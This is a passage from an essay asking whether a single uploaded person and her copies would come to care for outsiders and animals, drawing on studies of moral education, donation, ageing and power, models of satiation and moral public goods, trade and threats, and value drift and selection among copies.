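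Ada already knows that the animal is in pain, so that kind of neglect cannot be the only cause of her selfishness. In a second version of the game, the partner could veto the participant's choice, leaving both with nothing. Participants were more generous in that version, whether or not they were in a hurry, but the animal cannot veto Ada's choices.

### Studying ethics

Ethics professors have spent decades thinking about right and wrong, about as much as anyone does. To find out whether this makes them behave better, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed more than 500 American professors for *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014). They asked about matters such as voting, giving to charity, staying in touch with their mothers and eating meat, and checked some of the answers against records. The ethicists behaved about as well as the other philosophers and the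 professors in other fields.

The ethicists did hold stricter opinions on some subjects. About 60% of them thought it was bad to eat mammal meat regularly, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, and the differences between the groups in eating it were too small to rule out chance. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the study in 2019 with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. The ethicists again behaved no better on most questions, though this time they reported eating less meat.

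Neither study followed people over time, so they can't rule out that ethics attracts people who would have behaved worse without it. Professors might also treat their subject as a technical puzzle rather than as advice. But like the Tibetan monastics who denied having a lasting self and kept the medicine, the ethicists show that a person can accept a moral conclusion and behave much as before. A professor who thinks eating meat is wrong but loves the taste has to resist it at every dinner, while Ada could delete the craving in an afternoon if she wanted to.

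Experiments on students provide better evidence that moral study can affect behaviour, because researchers can randomly assign what they study. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer had one group of students at a Californian university read and discuss an argument against eating factory-farmed meat, while another group did the same with material on charitable giving. There were 1,143 students in total. When asked later, 43% of the first group and 29% of the second agreed that eating such meat was unethical. In campus food receipts for 495 of the students, 52% of each group's larger purchases contained meat before the class. Afterwards, the share fell to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other.

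In a follow-up with 730 students, meat purchases fell again. Half of them also watched a film with factory-farm footage, but it made no detectable difference, so the reading and discussion may have been enough. Most of the students probably already disliked cruelty to animals, and the class only had to connect that dislike to the meat they bought.

The drop is large for about an hour of discussion, but it shouldn't be extrapolated over a million years. If every further class cut the remaining meat purchases in the same proportion, ten classes would bring them down to about 12%, and ethicists who had taught the subject for decades would eat almost no meat. They still eat it often enough to suggest that the effect levels off or fades between classes. The comparison is rough, since many ethicists never work on animals, but it is the only available evidence on whether such small effects add up.

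### Being given an argument

Donation experiments resemble Ada's choice more closely, because participants give up something for someone who cannot repay them. Schwitzgebel and Christopher McVey reported in 2018 that a moving story about a child in need made people give more to charity, while philosophical arguments for giving did not. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest for an argument that would increase donations. The winning entry, by Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer, raised the average donation from about $2.60 to about $4 out of a possible $10 bonus.

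Lindauer, Singer and several psychologists also tested arguments in a preregistered experiment, *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior* (2020). Their argument started from Singer's example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. Most people agree that they should wade in even if it ruins their clothes, and Singer argues that a child dying of poverty far away has the same claim on them. The argument also explained why evolution might have made people care less about distant strangers. It raised donations about as much as an emotional appeal with a picture of a single child. Combining the two appeals did not raise donations significantly more than using one alone.

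So an argument can move people to give, at least within minutes of reading it. But Singer's argument works only on someone who would save the child in the pond, and the founder might or might not. If she has even a weak wish to save the child, a good argument could extend it to cases she had never thought about. Over a million years she could hear every argument anyone can invent, including every argument for ignoring the child. Researchers have rarely looked for the most effective case for selfishness, but someone whose copies had that long to think would probably find it.

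Ada may also hear arguments from fewer people. Students and donors hear from teachers and campaigners who disagree with them, while Ada's companions all started with her opinions. One of them might change her mind and try to persuade the others, perhaps with unusual success because they share a background, but none of the experiments tested this.

### Growing old

If reflection and experience make people kinder, older people should be more generous than younger ones. On average, they do give away more money. *Aging and Altruism* (Sparrow et al., 2021) combined 16 studies that compared adults over 60 with adults under 35, and found that the older group's average was 0.61 standard deviations higher. If generosity follows a bell curve, the average older participant was more generous than about 73% of the younger ones.

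An item in the Association for Psychological Science's *Members in the Media* raises the objection that older people may have more money, care less about it, or want to look generous. Sparrow and colleagues found that the age gap did not depend on income, education, or features of the studies that might encourage people to show off. But *Are Older Adults More Prosocial Than Younger Adults?* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a larger meta-analysis of 46 studies with more than 170,000 participants, found a significant gap only where the older participants had higher socioeconomic status than the younger ones. The overall gap was also smaller, at 0.31 standard deviations.

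Li and colleagues also found that the gap depended on the kind of generosity. It was 0.53 for sharing, which mostly meant giving away money, but only 0.11 for helping, which could have been chance. In one study they mention, participants could donate their time, and older adults were less willing to do so than younger ones. People seem to give more freely of whatever they have plenty of. That fits the link between wealth and generosity that Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, though the link is weak.

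It is unclear how much of the age difference in generosity comes from experience, because nearly all of this research compares different people at one moment, and the old may differ because they grew up in another time. Sparrow named this as a limitation in an interview for PsyPost's *Older adults exhibit more altruism than younger adults*. *Age differences in prosociality across the adult lifespan*, which combined 120 samples and included middle-aged people, also found that prosociality rises with age, but only slightly. Generosity may not keep rising, since Sparrow and colleagues' meta-analysis found a smaller gap in studies whose older participants were very old. They suggest that failing health and shrinking social circles may be responsible, neither of which would affect an emulation.

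One explanation of the age gap suggests that the founder, Ada, may not become more generous as she ages. According to socioemotional selectivity theory, which Li and colleagues describe, young people feel that they have unlimited time and concentrate on learning, while older people feel that time is short and turn to what is emotionally meaningful, which often includes helping others. Ada can still have most of her life ahead of her at a hundred thousand years old, so if the theory is right, she may keep the outlook of a twenty-year-old more or less forever. But if people become more generous because they have more experience of life, living much longer could make her more generous.

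*The effect of conversation on altruism* discusses a study of 46,576 people in 67 countries, in which Jo Cutler and colleagues found that older adults gave away more in a hypothetical choice but favoured charities in their own country more strongly than younger adults did. Members of a lineage that aged in the same way might grow kinder to one another long before they considered anybody else.

### Having power over others

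History's many cruel rulers don't show that power makes people cruel, because people who fight their way to power may be unusual from the start. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by assigning power at random. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues put some participants in charge of real payments to themselves and their followers. A leader could choose an option that was good for the whole group, or one that increased her own pay but left the group with less in total.

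In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders took more at the group's expense when they had more followers or more options to choose from. In the second, with 240 people, leaders made repeated decisions. Those who had scored higher on honesty behaved better at first, but still behaved worse as time went on. Leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone took the most.

The participants were strangers playing for modest sums, and "over time" meant within a laboratory session. Nobody would remember a greedy leader the next day. Ada lives among copies who remember everything and have as much power as she does, so the experiment is a poor guide to how she would treat Beth. It is a better guide to how she would treat the outsiders, who, like the followers, have no way to respond. The role of testosterone is harder to interpret. An emulation detailed enough to act like the founder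 would have to reproduce the effects of her hormones, but the copies could reduce those effects if they wanted to.

Power may also strengthen the dispositions people already have. In experiments published in 2001, Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh seated some students in a professor's chair and others in the visitor's chair, then let them choose tasks and leave the rest to someone else. In the professor's chair, students who usually attended to other people's needs became more considerate, while those who thought of relationships as exchanges became more self-serving. Results from subtle cues like this have often failed to replicate, so this one deserves caution. But it resembles what Chen and Krajbich found with time pressure, and if it holds for real power, a founder who was mostly indifferent to others would become more self-serving.

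### Moral change over generations

The only evidence on change over longer periods comes from whole societies. The World Values Survey has asked people around the world about their values since 1981. The political scientist Christian Welzel, who has long worked on the survey, found growing support in most regions for personal freedom and equal opportunities. In *Freedom Rising* (2013), he attributed this mainly to people having more money, education and contact with others, which makes freedoms more useful to them.

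*Worldwide Divergence of Values* (2024), by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, makes the trend look less like a general discovery. Survey answers from 76 countries showed that national values moved apart between 1981 and 2022, most of all on tolerance and self-expression. The largest split was between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values, and neighbouring countries became more alike over the period. If good arguments had caused most of the change, it probably would not have followed income and geography so closely, though people in some places may have had more freedom to discuss those arguments.

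The survey also measures tolerance better than sacrifice. A man who stops objecting to divorce has changed his values without giving anything up, but Ada would have to give up something, even if it was only 1 unit.

Britain's campaign against slavery is a better comparison because it was expensive. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost the country nearly 2% of its national income every year for about sixty years, which is hard to explain by self-interest alone. Kaufmann and Pape give much of the credit to a religious minority that cared intensely about slavery and often held the balance of power between the parties in Parliament. Enslaved people also fought for their own freedom. They overthrew slavery in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in the 1790s, and their huge revolt in Jamaica in the winter of 1831–32 came shortly before Parliament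 voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. Historians still argue about how much each of these mattered.

Animals cannot protest, so the way people treat them helps to show what people do from conviction rather than under pressure. Britain passed a law against the cruel treatment of cattle in 1822, and the European Union banned the barren battery cage for hens from 2012, both because some people cared enough to campaign. Yet the world produces far more meat than it did in 1822, most of it by methods those campaigners would have hated. Concern for animals has won some limits on cruelty but has done much less to stop people from using them.

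The outsiders in the founder's world would depend on conviction too. The copies would have more money and time than any human society, which should help if wealth makes people tolerant. But the British campaign began among people whose upbringing and religion set them apart from their neighbours, and everyone in the lineage has the same upbringing. A campaign for the animal would have to start with a copy who had come to care about it on her own.

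## Whether self-interested wants leave resources for others

A copy who campaigned for the animal might not have to change her companions much. Giving up one unit of resources is a real sacrifice for somebody who owns ten units but a trivial one for somebody who owns a galaxy. Some people expect a rich future to be a kind one for this reason. They think that selfish wants run out, and that even weak altruism then determines what happens to the remaining resources.

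### A weak preference and a hundred billion stars

MacAskill and Moorhouse set out this argument in the Forethought essay on convergence, though it only partly persuades them. Most people have both selfish and altruistic preferences. The selfish ones usually weaken quickly as people satisfy them. A second house adds less to its owner's life than the first, and a tenth adds almost nothing. The altruistic ones weaken more slowly, since the tenth child cured of malaria gains as much as the first. A poor woman may spend nearly all her money on herself, but if she becomes rich enough, spending another pound on somebody else will do more good by her own standards.

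Uploads might reach that point early, because software can supply luxuries using few resources. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes that superintelligent machines give each person a private simulated world that adjusts to their wishes. It cites an estimate by Nick Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of such worlds. If that is roughly right, the founder could have a thousand worlds to herself and leave nearly all of that energy untouched.

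Some illustrative arithmetic, with invented numbers, shows how little altruism the argument needs. Suppose the founder owns *R* stars, keeps *s* of them and uses the rest for other people's good. Her satisfaction is

ln(*s*) + *a*(*R* − *s*).

The term ln(*s*) rises by the same amount each time the number of stars she keeps doubles, so going from one star to two pleases her as much as going from a million to two million. The weight *a* is what she gains from each star that goes to others. One more star for herself is worth about 1/*s*, which shrinks as she keeps more. She keeps stars until that value falls to *a*, which happens when she has 1/*a* stars.

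Suppose *R* is 100 billion stars and *a* is one millionth. If the founder owned only one star, she would value a small amount of extra resources for herself a million times as much as the same amount for others, and would seem thoroughly selfish. But with 100 billion stars, she keeps a million and gives away the other 99.999%.

The weight she gives to other people's good can be tiny, but it has to be more than 1/*R*, which here is one hundred-billionth. Below that, she keeps everything. More stars lower the threshold, but a founder who gives other people's good no weight will keep even the last star if it brings her the slightest pleasure, and the argument gives no reason to think that being rich would change her mind.

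Helping others also requires having stars left to give. If several civilisations were racing to claim stars, one that stopped early to help others might lose most of them to faster rivals. It could avoid this by expanding as fast as its rivals and becoming generous only when no more stars were within reach. That point would come eventually, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach. Instructions for what to do then would add almost nothing to its probes' load. The founder has no rivals, so she would not have to wait before helping others.

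### One owner or ten billion

If the same stars were divided equally among ten billion people with the founder's preferences, each person would get ten. Each would keep a million stars if she had them, so she would keep all ten. Nobody would give anything away, although these people care about others exactly as much as the founder, who gave away nearly everything.

A binding agreement that everyone give the same amount changes this. For each star a person gives up, ten billion stars then go towards others' good, which is worth 10,000 to her. She is now willing to give until she has only a ten-thousandth of a star left. Together, the ten billion people keep a million stars, the same as the single owner. Each of them is also far better off by her own standards, as her satisfaction rises from about 2.3 to about 99,990.

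In this model, whether people can make agreements matters as much as who owns the stars. This holds only if everyone values the same public good. If each person cares about a different cause, her neighbours' gifts are worth nothing to her. In an agreement among *m* people, each still wants to keep 1,000,000/*m* stars. Since each person has ten, an agreement among 100,000 people or fewer would achieve nothing. If the ten billion people were split evenly among 100,000 causes, each cause would have 100,000 supporters, which is too few. MacAskill and Moorhouse's doubts about moral convergence would therefore weaken the case for the equitable programme too, though people don't have to agree on everything to share one cause.

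Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines agreements of this kind in detail. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. But each person would like the others to provide it. In the example, someone who secretly keeps her ten stars gains about 11.5 in satisfaction and loses only a hundred-thousandth, because her own gift hardly affects the total.

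One remedy is a contract that takes effect only if enough people sign. Forethought modelled contracts that needed signatures from 90% of the population. With 1,000 people who each valued the shared good 1% as much as their private good, the contract had about a one-in-three chance of taking effect. With 100 million people, the chance was 99% if they valued the shared good 0.1% as much, but 0.001% if they valued it 0.001% as much. In that last case, each signer would have received a benefit worth $900 for $1, but people held back because they hoped the contract would succeed without them.

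Uploads can also avoid contributing to the shared good by editing themselves to stop caring about it. The contract's organisers will then leave them out, since they would refuse to sign, and others may fund the good they used to want. If everyone does this, nobody is left to fund it. The organisers could promise in advance to include anyone who had ever cared, but people might hurry to edit themselves first. Forethought considers government taxation the best solution at present.

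The founder's copies have the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose she divides her stars equally among 1,000 copies who are selfish in the instance sense. Each looks after herself alone and gives outsiders' good a weight of one millionth. Without an agreement, each copy keeps a million stars, and together they keep 1% of the total. With 100,000 copies, they keep everything. But the founder can bind them all before the scan, as she could with the hardware they were to share. If she expects to be any one of the copies with equal probability, she will most prefer a rule that keeps only a million stars for the whole lineage.

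The exact match between one owner and ten billion comes from assuming that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of one's own stars. If it grew with their square root, it would level off more slowly, and the sole owner would keep all 100 billion stars, while ten billion people with an agreement would keep 25 between them. If each person instead wanted only one star for herself, and valued it above anything an agreement could buy with it, the sole owner would keep one star and ten billion people would keep ten billion. Forethought tried several kinds of preference and found that agreements never reduced spending on the shared good, but spreading ownership sometimes did.

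The model also leaves out differences in how much real people care. A single founder with a weight of zero gives nothing. If one in a thousand of the ten billion people cared enough to give away half her stars, together they would give 50 million stars without any agreement. That is a small share of the total, but it does not depend on one person's character.

### Wants that never run out

The satiation argument fails if the founder wants more of something without limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone can coherently want 2,000 blissful copies of herself twice as much as 1,000. A founder might also want to collect galaxies for their own sake, or to have ever more shrines to herself. In the model, such a person gains a fixed amount *b* from every star she keeps. If *b* is greater than *a*, she keeps all the stars, however many there are.

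Forethought gives an example with ten billion people and $100 trillion. Everyone wants ordinary comforts, which they value less the more they have, and simulations of themselves, which they value just as much however many they have. They also value a shared good, such as new civilisations full of happy people, but only one five-billionth as much as simulations of themselves.

| Who decides | Ordinary comforts | Simulations of themselves | The shared good |
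|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | nothing |
| Ten billion people acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | nothing |
| Ten billion people with an agreement | $1 trillion | nothing | $99 trillion |

The sole owner gives nothing to the shared good, even though she cares about it a little. The ten billion can still spend nearly everything on it, because an agreement multiplies each person's contribution by ten billion, which more than makes up for how little each cares. An agreement among fewer than five billion people would not be enough. With wants of this kind, an equitable programme can therefore become generous in a way the founder cannot. Her copies could do the same only if they differed enough to want different things for themselves while still sharing some concern for others.

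Whether the founder's wants leave resources for others depends on what she counts as her interest. If she only wants at least one copy to carry on, she will have enough once that copy is safe and has some backups in distant places. If she counts the good of all her copies equally and thinks that more happy copies are better, she will never have enough. This lineage reading makes Ada share with Beth, but it could also be the worst reading for the animal, because any star used to help an outsider could have supported more copies. A tendency to want more copies may also spread by selection.

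The desire for rank is another that more resources cannot satisfy. If Ada and Beth each want the bigger palace, a thousand times as many stars would let both build larger palaces, but still only one of them could have the bigger one. But competition for rank need not use many resources. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests that people who compete for status may spend their money on land on Earth or the best-looking stars, which would leave most computing power cheap for other uses. This seems plausible for people who want rare things. It would not help if the copies competed to have the most computing power, although he thinks that unlikely.

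Some wants do harm even when they are limited. Yampolskiy's private worlds would let a user be a king, a slave or a malevolent actor. The other inhabitants of such a world could be "philosophical zombies", which behave like people but feel nothing. A user who only wanted the appearance of cruelty would then hurt nobody, but zombies would not satisfy a tyrant who insisted on real victims. Yampolskiy acknowledges that some people may want to stop others from living as they choose, and might try to sabotage their worlds. If such a person kept only one star in 100,000, as the founder does in the first example, she would still have a million stars to keep victims on.

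The founder might be willing to create conscious servants with bad lives if they were useful to her, even though she is not cruel. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this as one way people who pursue their own good could make the world worse. Giving away 99.999% of her stars would not help the servants on the stars she kept.

### Planning for a very long life

A founder who expects to live for millions of years may also want a large reserve. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen ask when a person's own interests depend mainly on the far future, which they take to begin in a hundred years. They use "prudential" to mean good for the person herself rather than good overall.

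Gustafsson and Kosonen start with medicine that stops ageing. If people continued to die at the rate of Americans aged about 30, which is 0.13% a year, they would live for about 770 years on average. Someone who would otherwise expect to live another 50 years would need only an 8% chance of getting this medicine for most of her expected future years to be more than 100 years from now. Gustafsson and Kosonen also define a stronger version of this condition, in which the years after the next century outnumber those within it by at least 10,000 to one. That requires a yearly risk of death of no more than about one in a million. Stopping ageing would not reduce the risk that far by itself, but an upload with backups in many places might reach it.

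Gustafsson and Kosonen explain that a simulation that runs for a very long time may gradually discard old memories to make room for more useful knowledge. A founder who cares about direct psychological connections, and not just an unbroken chain of them, would then lose most of her selfish interest in the simulation.

Such a founder would not necessarily leave stars to outsiders, even if she seems to need fewer of them. By the time her memories had faded, a later self would control the stars and have her own next thousand years to provide for. Successive selves could therefore use all the stars, even if each wanted only a limited stretch of life. The founder could prevent this by giving the stars away early, but she would need some reason to prefer outsiders to her later selves.

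A selfish person with such a long future would agree with an altruist on many practical matters, such as preventing wars, protecting the hardware and not wasting energy. They would disagree about how to use the energy they saved. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the possibility that altruists will come to own more of the world because they save for other people's futures while selfish people spend. But selfish people who expect to enjoy the distant future themselves have a reason to save just as much, so altruists would lose this advantage in a world of uploads.

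### What people do with more money

The satiation argument predicts that people give away a larger share of their wealth as they become richer. Barnett (2023) doubts this in *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*. He was writing about AI systems that do what their users want. He expects these systems to make people enormously rich, but predicts that people will use them mostly for their own consumption. As evidence, he cites figures showing that only 3.1% of American household spending in 2019 went to gifts and charity. People today are many times richer than their ancestors were centuries ago, yet they still mostly look after themselves, their families and their friends.

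The very rich do not clearly behave differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the total wealth of billionaires at about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. If their wants were logarithmic, as in the model, and they gave even a small weight to the good of others, most of them should give far more. Forethought notes that people today seem closer to setting aside a fixed share for good causes, whatever the price of doing good.

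This is evidence against the argument, but nobody alive is nearly as rich as the founder. A billionaire can still buy a newspaper, a football club or a rocket company, and he may want money to leave to his children. Even if the founder gave away only a fixed share, outsiders would receive a lot. At 3%, they would get three billion stars. That could be more than enough to look after every animal and every human who never uploaded, though it would be too small a share to determine the galaxy's future.

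Barnett (2024) uses the same claim in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* to support a larger argument that, from a utilitarian point of view, a future run by AIs with different preferences from ours might be no worse than one run by humans. He describes most human preferences as indexical, since people want happiness, comfort and wealth mainly for themselves and their families. Greenblatt replied in the comments that the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they claim is altruism, and he guessed that the fractions would grow. Greenblatt's claim and the 6% figure could both be true if many rich people plan to give most of their money away later, though they may change their minds.

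Greenblatt also argued that present spending is a poor guide to the distant future, because he expects human preferences to change far more in the next ten million years than they did in the last two thousand, as people reflect and become much more intelligent. And he thinks a small group of altruists could have a large effect. Suppose people with 10% of the world's resources want to use computing power to create good lives, while the other 90% belongs to people who compete for status. If the second group mostly wants rare things, the first can buy most of the computing power cheaply.

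Barnett and Greenblatt then disagreed about how much value comes from using resources selfishly. Barnett said that a utilitarian should value happiness equally whether the motive behind it is selfish or altruistic, so an intensely good experience counts as much when a mind gives it to itself as when it gives it to somebody else. Greenblatt answered that selfish people would create very few happy beings. If ten billion humans used the galaxy to please themselves, there would still be only ten billion of them, whereas an altruist could use the same resources to create vastly more happy beings.

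The founder may be an exception to Greenblatt's point. If she wants as many happy copies of herself as possible, she will fill the stars with happy beings for selfish reasons. A utilitarian might be fairly pleased with that, but someone who valued variety or cared about the animal would be less pleased. Greenblatt's other replies are less helpful in her case. Reflection might make her kinder, but the evidence for that is mixed, and cheap computing power helps only if someone in the lineage wants to use it for others.

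### Trade between people who want different things

One altruist in the lineage could do a lot of good, because she could pay others to help without persuading them to share her values. Suppose that after a few thousand years Beth comes to care about animals and Ada does not. Ada would have to give up 1 unit of resources to spare an animal a month of pain. Beth offers her 2 units to do it, and Ada accepts. The animal benefits even though it has nothing to trade.

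MacAskill and Moorhouse base much of their optimism on deals like this. In one of their examples, most people want a comfortable, familiar utopia, while a minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. People can also gain from trade if some care more than others about having resources close to home or soon. They can sometimes share the same resources, too. For example, if some value bliss and others wisdom, they might create beings who are both blissful and wise.

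Trade achieves less between people whose wants have no limit. Forethought points out that if two such people each control a galaxy, a perfect compromise can at most double what either gets. Having similar values may not help. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both care about worship but believe in different gods. The two worshippers may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no act of worship would serve both gods. However, MacAskill and Moorhouse think people who want resources without limit are more likely to be altruists than people in general are, and guess that they are about ten times as likely.

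Concentrating power in a few hands makes trade less useful, because it makes it less likely that anyone with resources holds the right values. The single-founder programme is an extreme case, since it starts with only one set of values. The founder has nobody to trade with, and the animal has to wait for someone like Beth. From the first day, the equitable programme would include people who cared about animals.

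Trade also makes threats possible. Once Ada knows that Beth will give up resources to protect animals, she can threaten to torment a thousand of them unless Beth hands over half her stars. Ada gains nothing from hurting animals and might never have thought of it if Beth had not cared. If Beth refuses and Ada carries out the threat, the animals are worse off than if nobody had cared about them. If Beth gives in, she loses resources she would have used to help them. Kind people are at a disadvantage because they may be less willing to make threats of their own.

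MacAskill and Moorhouse think threats could undo much of the good that trade does. On views that give suffering more weight than happiness, even a small share of resources spent carrying out threats could outweigh everything else. They say they have not studied the problem closely. Little has been published on it because learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely, so researchers are reluctant to spread their work. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent machines to make contracts that nobody can break, which would help honest traders. But they are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would last.

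Before making her copies, the founder has a selfish reason to ban threats between them. She is as likely to become the copy who hands over resources as the copy who receives them, so she gains nothing on average from these transfers, and carrying out a threat uses up resources. But a ban on threats to harm another copy would not protect Beth, because Ada is threatening the animals. To write a ban that did, the founder would have to foresee that one of her copies might someday care about animals enough to give up resources for their safety.

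## How editing, copying and selection change values over time

Beth could come to care about animals because an argument persuaded her. She could also come to care by accident, if she sharpened her hearing to enjoy music and then found that she could not bear an animal's cries. Or her lineage could become kinder without any copy changing her mind, if the copies who already liked animals made more copies of themselves than the others. The last two kinds of change involve no weighing of reasons, and they could just as easily make the lineage crueller. Over millions of years, they might affect its values more than thinking does.

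### Edits with side effects

An uploaded mind can edit itself to carry out what it decided on reflection, as Ada would if she removed her indifference to strangers. Edits made for other purposes are less predictable. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, points out that a strengthened or newly added mental capacity could interact with the rest of the mind in ways nobody can fully foresee. Ada might make herself less prone to boredom so that she can finish some accounts, then find that she no longer misses her friends.

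Some changes also trap the person who makes them. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong about enhancing human brains, describes an epileptic patient whose brain electrode happened to stimulate an erotic circuit. She kept pressing the button that activated it until she was neglecting all her obligations. The post treats crippling states like this as less dangerous to the world than changes that leave a person fully competent, such as losing empathy for outsiders. Others would soon notice if a copy did nothing but press a button. Losing her last sympathy for the animal would be harder to notice, because she could go on working and talking as before.

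### Drift

Value drift is a change in values that the earlier self would not have endorsed. Faulty copying need not cause much of it, since Bostrom expects error-correcting codes to make copying errors negligible, and uploads could check each copy against the original before running it. Experience is harder to control. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, another forum post, notes that an emulation made from a single scan would tend to drift from the original person, and would have to keep studying her to keep understanding what she wanted. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson suggests that some copies would drift on purpose. He thinks a member of a million-copy family would try especially hard to be different, including in her values.

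Whether value drift matters depends partly on whose approval counts. In the comments under *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in*, one person says that people usually endorse the way their values change, so drift is not necessarily bad. Another disagrees, guessing that about 70% of this approval is tautology, because people use their new values to judge those same values, 20% is rationalisation, and only 10% reflects what the earlier self would have said if asked.

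An upload could wake a saved copy of herself and ask whether it approves of how her values have changed, but the answer might depend on the copy's age. If an upload named Ada woke a copy from last year, it might approve of everything that had changed since. The same might be true every year for a million years, even though the original Ada would be horrified by the result.

Hanson also mentions that an upload might go mad or gradually lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, which could make very long reflection impossible. If nobody could repair this, the lineage could survive only by returning to younger backups. The older copies could record their arguments for the younger ones, but any change in values that depended on having lived for a thousand years would be lost.

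### What cheap copying favours

Hanson illustrates selection with an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she agrees because the copy can expect to earn enough for a life worth living. She keeps agreeing to such offers until there are so many contract lawyers that their wage has fallen to the lowest she would accept. By then, a large fraction of all contract lawyers are copies of her, and they share her willingness to live on that wage. Hanson expects the same in one trade after another, so that most uploads descend from the few capable people willing to work for the least pay. Lenders would speed this up by looking for such people, since they would be the most likely to repay the cost of their copies.

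The founder's copies start out rich and don't need wages, but they would not stay rich if anyone could copy herself freely. A population of a thousand copies growing by 1% a year would reach about 10<sup>46</sup> in ten thousand years. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources much more slowly than an exponentially growing population would use them.

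Selection can also begin before anything runs short. Suppose that one copy in a billion has a slightly stronger wish to make copies, so her line grows 1% faster than everyone else's in each round of copying. The ratio of her line to the rest starts at one to a billion and rises by a factor of 1.01 each round. The two groups are equal in number when

1.01<sup>*n*</sup> = 1,000,000,000,

which gives *n* = ln(10<sup>9</sup>)/ln(1.01), or about 2,080 rounds. After roughly 460 more rounds, her line makes up 99% of the population. If each round takes a year, the whole change takes about 2,500 years. With an advantage of only 0.1%, her line would need about 20,700 rounds to draw level, which is still a short time for a lineage that lasts millions of years.

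In this example, the typical opinion in the lineage would change completely even if every copy spent the whole period thinking about ethics and kept her original opinions.

The advantage has to pass reliably from copy to copy. If 1% of the fast-growing line lost the extra wish in each round, the line's ratio to the rest would be multiplied by 1.01 × 0.99, or 0.9999, each time, so it would slowly shrink relative to the rest. Drift can therefore cancel selection when the two act in opposite directions. Hanson doubts that uploads could count on drift to do this, because copying passes on values much more accurately than human upbringing does.

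Hanson argues that uploads who copied themselves wildly would become numerous for a while but end up with less wealth and fewer descendants. Those who copied too little would also lose out. He expects selection to favour uploads who get the best long-term return on all their spending, including copies, training and leisure. Rest would survive to the extent that it made people work better. "Frills" that did not pay for themselves would disappear, and so would a strong fear of death. For example, a venture may pay off hugely but will most likely leave a new copy bankrupt and without hardware. Lineages that regard this outcome as dying will miss such chances, leaving them to lineages that regard it as no worse than forgetting a drunken party.

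Hanson's later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), predicts a world dominated by about a thousand clans, each descended from one unusually able human. Clan members would often make copies for a single job and retire them when the job ended. In notes on the book, Oesterheld suggests that this might lead members to see the clan as what matters morally, much as some people care more about saving a species than about individual animals.

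His notes contain conflicting hints about whether uploads would care about outsiders. Uploads would not eat animals or test drugs on them, so they would have less reason to avoid thinking about animals' suffering. But they would probably suffer little, which might make them care less about suffering in general, and they would have little money to give away. Hanson also expects uploads living near subsistence to return to the values of farming societies, which include hard work and self-sacrifice but also less concern about the domination of foreigners, slaves and animals. Oesterheld thinks that arguments like these should shift anyone's estimates by single percentage points at most.

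Copying gives a stronger reason for pessimism. Suppose that half the lineage comes to share Beth's concern for animals, and that the resources they spend on animals slow their growth, so the other half grows 1% faster each round. After the same 2,080 rounds, the copies that care about animals are outnumbered by about a billion to one. Loyalty to other copies does not carry this penalty, because resources that Beth gives to a copy with the same values can still be used to make more copies with those values. Kindness to a trading partner may also bring back as much as it uses. Animals have nothing to give back, so selection works against anyone who helps them.

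Beth's side could avoid the penalty by delaying its help until there was nowhere left to expand, as a civilisation racing for stars could. Selection would not work against a wish to help that caused no disadvantage in the meantime, but it would not preserve the wish either, so Beth's descendants would have to keep it intact without acting on it until the expansion ended.

### Competition that removes what people value

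In one of Bostrom's scenarios of where such competition might eventually lead, uploads can buy mental skills instead of having them. Ada doesn't need to know arithmetic if she can hire an arithmetic module whenever she does her accounts. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words and an executive module to run her personal life according to her goals. Uploads who prefer to think for themselves are like people who grow their own vegetables, and they gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The world could end up full of extremely intelligent structures that contain no conscious beings.

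In the other scenario the workers stay conscious but do nothing except repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure." Jokes, music, friendship and love were useful to human ancestors but may not stay useful. Some of these activities spread because they advertised qualities that are hard to fake, as a peacock's tail advertises health. Bostrom argues that uploads might not need them for this purpose, because an upload could hire an auditor to inspect her mind and certify her abilities, which would take far fewer resources than writing poetry.

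People have been spared this kind of pressure partly because humans reproduce slowly. Human wants evolved for conditions that no longer exist, and evolution has not had time to adapt them to current ones. Bostrom observes, for example, that a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm at every opportunity, and few men do. Uploads could copy themselves in moments, so their wants might adapt quickly.

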